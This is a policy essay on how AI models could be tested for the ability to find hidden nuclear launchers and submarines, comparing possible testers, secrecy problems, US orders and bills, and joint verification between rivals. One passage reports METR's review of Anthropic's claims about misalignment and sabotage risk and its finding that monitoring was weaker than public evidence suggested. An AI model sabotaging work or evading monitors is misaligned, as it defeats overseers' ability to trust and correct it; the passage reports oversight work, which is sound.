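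Even if a government announces a test result, rivals may not believe it. A government would have an obvious motive to lie if it said its AI could not find Russian launchers, and it might be bluffing if it said the AI could. Results would be more believable if Russian or Chinese researchers could reproduce them, for example by running the same test on open data with a model that anyone can download.

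If a developer publishes only reassuring results, other countries can draw conclusions from what it withholds. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme. Similarly, if a developer reported low scores for three models in a row and nothing for the fourth, Russia and China could infer that the fourth model's results were worrying. A developer would do better to decide what it will publish before it knows the results.

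### Publishing some of the evidence

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is an example of reporting test results without releasing all the tasks. It includes public tests, which anyone can rerun, and private ones that it describes only in outline. One private set consists of sensitive biology questions. CAISI says little about this set except that it measures whether a model complies and in how much detail, not whether the answers are correct.

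Private tests also have a scientific advantage, because a model can't have memorised them. On a well-known public test of software engineering, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and the American model GPT-5.5 scored 81. On a private test that CAISI wrote, they scored 42 and 78. Memorised answers may not explain all of the wider gap, because the private test may also be harder. But a reader who saw only the public scores would have thought GLM-5.2 much closer to GPT-5.5 than it was.

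When tests involving hidden nuclear forces use secret data, publishing even the scores might reveal too much. A government could instead publish the threshold and say whether any model had crossed it. Outsiders would have to take that result on trust unless an independent reviewer had seen the evidence.

In October 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that the developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right. But Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its risk report, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

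METR could form that judgement because Anthropic let it see material that the public could not. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had also given METR (2026) an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR promised to publish a new review if later changes to the public version materially affected its opinion, which makes it harder for a company to win approval for one document and release another. A reviewer needs only a company's permission to see its commercial secrets, but reviewing tests on military data would require a security clearance, which the government could revoke.

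The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that, under the June order, the director of the NSA both sets the secret standard for cyber capability and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as reviewers. These centres have secure buildings, technical staff and no income from AI developers. Cleared agencies would keep the final decision. The Federation also wants the government to publish its criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to powerful models.

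This would work well against technical errors but less well against the conflict of interest specific to this subject. These centres work under contract for the Department of Defense, which would be the most likely user of a model that could find hidden missiles. A verdict from a Pentagon contractor would not reassure Beijing either.

A threshold written by officials could reveal secret information if it were published. The level they chose would hint at how much they thought the search for a country's nuclear forces had to improve before those forces were in danger, and therefore at how good the search already was. A company could set a threshold from public knowledge without revealing secrets, but it would have to guess where the danger began.

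## Who could run the tests

An organisation that tested models for the ability to find hidden nuclear forces would need access to the models, realistic data (most of it secret), and staff who understand both AI and the search for submarines and launchers. Others would also have to believe its findings, and someone would need the power to act on them. The table below compares eight candidates, none of which meets all these conditions.

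| Candidate | Access to models | Access to secrets | Expertise | Who might doubt its independence | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Complete, for their own models | Very little | Strong in AI, weak in military search | Anyone, because they sell the models | Can hold back a model or refuse a customer |
| US testing centre (CAISSI, formerly CAISI) | By agreement with five developers | Through staff of other agencies | AI testing | Rival states, and critics of White House influence | Mainly advises |
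| TRAINS Taskforce | Through the testing centre | Extensive | The widest mix | Rival states | None of its own |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Voluntary, for up to 30 days | Extensive | Intelligence and hacking | Rival states, because it might use the model | Decides which models the August programme covers |
| US nuclear weapons laboratories | By agreement | Extensive, especially on warheads | Nuclear weapons | Rival states | None |
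| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary | Through other British agencies | AI testing | Rival states | Little over American companies |
| Independent evaluators | Whatever a company allows | Rarely any | AI testing | Anyone, if the company pays them | Publicity |
| International body | None yet | None yet | Would have to recruit it | Probably the fewest people | Whatever its members granted |

### The American testing centre and its taskforce

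The US testing centre began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025, and by November 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Anthropic and OpenAI were the first developers to sign testing agreements with it, and three more joined in May 2026. According to NIST, the agreements let the centre examine models before and after release.

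The centre also leads the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which has the widest published remit of any of these bodies. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, from November 2024, lists the taskforce's areas as CBRN, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, "conventional military capabilities, and more". The ability to find missile trucks would count as a conventional military capability, because armies hunt conventional missiles in much the same way as they would hunt nuclear ones.

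The taskforce's founding members included the Department of Defense, the NSA, and the Department of Energy with ten of its laboratories. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. The founding announcement didn't name the Navy or the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, although these two probably hold the most useful data. The Department of Defense could bring in both.

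The testing seems much narrower than the remit. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a news item about the May agreements, reported that the tests would focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The taskforce does not appear to have published any test of conventional military capabilities.

The remit also assumes that the danger comes from other countries, since one of its stated aims is to "prevent adversaries from misusing American innovation". Testers pursuing that aim would check whether Russia or China could use an American model to find American submarines. They would have no reason to check whether the United States could use the same model to find Russian or Chinese submarines, which is what worries Moscow and Beijing.

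The results would not necessarily be shared widely, either. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a set of slides from March, lists distributing findings to key partners in the US national security community as one of the taskforce's goals. Those partners include the agencies most likely to want a model that can find missiles.

Developing a test of this kind could take years, and the centre has had little stability. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*. In November ABC News described the centre as "tiny" and still without a permanent leader. According to PBS News, officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, though the centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department.

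### The NSA and the August testing programme

Under Executive Order 14409, the June order on AI, the NSA's director decides whether a model's hacking ability passes a secret threshold. According to the text in the Federal Register, a developer can ask for this decision while a model is still in development. If the model passes the threshold, it becomes a "covered frontier model", and the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. Under the order, none of this may be read as a compulsory licence.

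The voluntary tests that followed in August measure models' hacking ability, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). Semafor reported that they would probably resemble evaluations already under way, so there is little reason to expect them to cover new subjects. The NSA may still see many models. Its deputy director wants access to "all" of them but did not name the companies taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

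The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to join, if the criteria are narrow, or if the review is too short. The criteria are the most obvious problem for hidden nuclear forces, because a model that excelled at interpreting satellite pictures but was poor at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model. This may matter little for now, since the leading models tend to be good at many things and the government would probably see them anyway, though it would not necessarily test them for this ability.

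Thirty days would be enough for automated tests, but not for a trial with human analysts, which can take months. The access period also depends on a developer planning to share the model with partners, so the scheme could miss a model that a company kept for its own staff.

The government has more power over developers than the word "voluntary" suggests. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking ability. Officials might also try to restrict a model that helped rivals find American submarines.

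### The weapons laboratories and Britain

The Department of Energy's nuclear weapons laboratories already have secure computers and cleared staff, and the agency that oversees them spent a year testing Claude for nuclear risks. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* acknowledges that no private company can replicate the government's secret intelligence, CBRN expertise or secure computing. The laboratories could help judge how much of an arsenal has to survive for retaliation to remain credible, but their weapons designers don't specialize in finding submarines, so the navy would have to supply most of the knowledge about sonar.

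The UK AI Security Institute has less access to secret American data, but Britain has a stronger motive to test than almost any other country because it may have only one missile submarine at sea. The Royal Navy could supply recordings of its own submarines, so British testers could study whether AI makes them easier to find without needing secrets about other countries' submarines. The institute's published work with its American counterpart on the Chinese model Kimi K3 covered only hacking. Russia would have little reason to trust a British result, since Britain is an American ally and has an interest in tracking Russian submarines.

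### Companies and the evaluators they hire

AI companies could start soonest. They have the unreleased models, staff who can draw out what those models can do, and enough public data for a rough first test. Anthropic's September study of locating people showed that a company can measure a military ability without government secrets. But a company could have a reason to play down its results if a high score might delay a release, or to exaggerate them if a high score might help sell the model to a defence ministry.

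Outside auditors could check the work. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball describes it in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* as a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls. In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. None of the published deadlines mentions a particular capability, so a company could meet them all without anyone testing whether its models can find launchers.

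A company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies selected. The usual proposal is more government involvement. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other organisations asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors, because there are only about five frontier developers to cover.

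Those arguments are strong for biological weapons, where companies have an interest in a favourable result and the government doesn't. They are weaker for hidden nuclear forces, because a government assessor would be independent of the company that made the model but not of the armed forces that might use it. It would make sense to divide the work here. Companies and private evaluators could test models on public data and discuss the results freely, and cleared officials could test the same models on secret data.

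### What the bills before Congress would add

In early December 2026, Congress had three main proposals for regulating frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ most in who would do the testing (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Proposal | Who would test | Control over models | Other features |
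|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside companies | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release | Testing before internal as well as public use |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government must approve an advanced model before its release | Turns the administration's present approach into a formal licence |
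| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The government could block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |

Hashim and colleagues mention no test of military capabilities in any of the three proposals, but the proposals could still make one possible. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act would have required developers to assess catastrophic risks, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The legal definition of catastrophic risk would determine whether that included a risk to nuclear deterrence. Under the SAFE AI Act, the regulator could presumably write a standard on the subject.

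The SAFE AI Act would also let government evaluators see models that a company meant to use only internally, which the August programme does not. A model doing advanced sensor research inside a company could matter well before the public had access to it. But most of the Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress approved it in early 2027, regular testing would not begin until the second half of 2028. The commerce secretary, however, could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

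All three proposals rely on the power to block a model's release, but a government could still obtain a blocked model under contract. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That liability would not cover a military's search for missiles, which would be intended. The commerce secretary, who would decide whether to block a model, serves the same president as the defence secretary, who might want to use it.

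### When the tester might use what it finds

A government that learns a model can find another country's nuclear forces has an obvious reason to use the model and say nothing. This conflict of interest is much milder in the areas that governments test now. Executive Order 14409, for example, provides for tests and also sets up a clearinghouse that finds flaws in software and coordinates the repairs. When a model finds a flaw in a widely used program, the American government wants most users to repair it. But only China can repair a flaw in how it hides its missile trucks, and the American government may prefer that the flaw remain.

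Three days after signing the order, President Trump signed a separate memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes the memorandum's purpose as putting the most advanced AI into the hands of "America's warfighters and intelligence professionals", and says agencies should adapt the best commercial and open-source technology for their missions. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum also requires the systems to be reliable, controllable and operated within the law. These requirements would not rule out a system that is very good at finding Russian missiles.

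The same officials would often be responsible for both testing for these capabilities and using them. The NSA judges how dangerous a model is and also gathers foreign intelligence. The president chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the government's new Super Intelligence Force, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force negotiated the companies' audit deadlines, and Clayton also oversees the agencies that watch foreign arsenals. There is no evidence that any of these officials has concealed a finding that a model has such capabilities, but none of them has a clear duty to consider how a rival would react.

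Suppose a secret test showed that a model would help the United States locate 14 of a rival's 20 launchers instead of 8. American planners who believe in damage limitation would see a chance to save cities if war came, and would want to keep the result secret. For the rival, the result would mean that 6 launchers might survive an attack instead of 12. If the rival learned of the test from a spy or a newspaper, it would also have to guess what else the United States was hiding.

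The conflict is smaller when a government tests for threats to its own forces. The US Navy would want to know whether a model could expose American submarines, and it would have good reason to fix any weakness it found. But defensive testing is hard to separate from offensive testing in practice. A model that can pick out an American submarine from faint recordings may also be able to pick out a Russian one, so a test commissioned for defence could still reveal a way to attack.

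Congress could reduce the conflict by requiring testers to report such findings to the committees that oversee intelligence, so that the agencies with a use for the model would not decide alone. Legislators with access to classified information might press for restraint or for talks with the rival, but they might equally want the model adopted quickly.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Developers and their military customers can also disagree about how a model may be used. Anthropic, one of the four AI companies that won large Pentagon contracts in 2025, told the Pentagon that it could not use the company's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and a legal battle with the administration followed, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*.

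Neither restriction would clearly cover using a model to search for nuclear forces. If a model estimated where a foreign launcher might be and an officer decided what to do, the model would not be spying on Americans or firing a weapon by itself. A developer that wanted to forbid this use would need a separate rule, and it might not think to write one unless it had tested for the ability. Even with such a rule, the Pentagon could turn to one of its other suppliers, so one company's refusal might only delay the military's use of such a model.

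The dispute also affected the testing centre. Collin Burns lost the job of director after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic, MeriTalk reports, citing the *Washington Post*. People who know how to test frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them. If the government treats that experience as a sign of divided loyalty, it will have fewer qualified testers to choose from and very few who also know about submarines.

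Such distrust would affect how each side read the other's results. If Anthropic announced that a model was dangerously good at finding launchers and refused to supply it for that purpose, officials might suspect that the company had designed the test to justify the refusal. If the Pentagon then found the model harmless, Anthropic might suspect that officials wanted to avoid the restriction. A reviewer that both sides accepted could help, provided it could see the secret data and was free to disagree with the Pentagon.

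### Could rivals test together?

An agreement between rivals might reassure the governments that have most to fear from a first strike. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) explains that governments cannot dismiss the worst case when a technology is dangerous enough. American planners never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike, and Russia and China fear an American one today. If tests showed that AI added little to the search for hidden weapons, and each side could check the result, both might avoid spending heavily on a threat that did not exist. If the tests showed that AI added a great deal, the threatened side could improve its concealment before a crisis instead of during one.

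Checking compliance is the hard part. Panda and McKeon distinguish between inspections within a state and verification between states. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects within states to check that they are not diverting material from civilian nuclear programmes into weapons. In verification between states, each state checks whether its treaty partners are keeping their promises. This can involve very intrusive inspections, as under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, or work entirely from a distance, as the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban does.

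Testing whether a model can find nuclear forces would be a form of verification between states, but it would be unusually hard to do at a distance. Instruments in other countries can record the ground shaking from a nuclear explosion, but a navy that improves its sonar software produces no comparable signal. An inspector would have to see the model, the data and the results, and a navy would probably refuse to show a rival any of them.

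Open-weight models are an exception, because American and Chinese researchers could compare scores on a public test without revealing anything about their own armed forces. A partial precedent is the Joint Verification Experiments of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods. Agreement on a score would show that the two sides could measure the ability in the same way, but not what either military could do after retraining the model on secret data.

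The country with the best models might refuse even joint testing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a far more ambitious bargain, which would halt the development of superintelligent AI until someone could build it safely. According to the paper, the United States would give up its technological lead, risk leaking sensitive information through verification, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Joint testing would cost industry very little, because companies could keep building models. The risk of leaks would remain, and the leading state would be helping its rival find and repair a weakness. American leaders would see that as a loss if they thought better detection might one day save American cities.

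They would also have something to gain, because most deployed American long-range warheads are on submarines, and a Chinese or open-weight model might soon match whatever an American model can do. A leading state that expected to lose its lead within a year would have good reason to agree on warnings and limits while it still had something to offer. If it expected its lead to grow, as Govind Pimpale does, it would be more tempted to wait.

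Governments may find it easier to endorse a general principle, because they can do so without letting anyone examine what their navies can hear. For example, heads of state issued a joint "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" in September 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *White House working group on AI*.

Panda and McKeon think politics has usually been a bigger obstacle to nuclear verification than technology, and expect the same for AI. They still urge experts to do the technical work before a political opportunity appears. They also want AI and nuclear specialists to talk to each other more, and propose an exchange between experts on verification. If the exchange covered hidden nuclear forces, nuclear specialists could explain which improvements in detection would alarm a rival, and AI evaluators could explain how little a score of 90 per cent may prove. The group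 would also need people who have hunted submarines or studied satellite pictures for a living, since many nuclear specialists have done neither. Retired officers might be the easiest to recruit, but they would still have to keep the secrets they learned in service.
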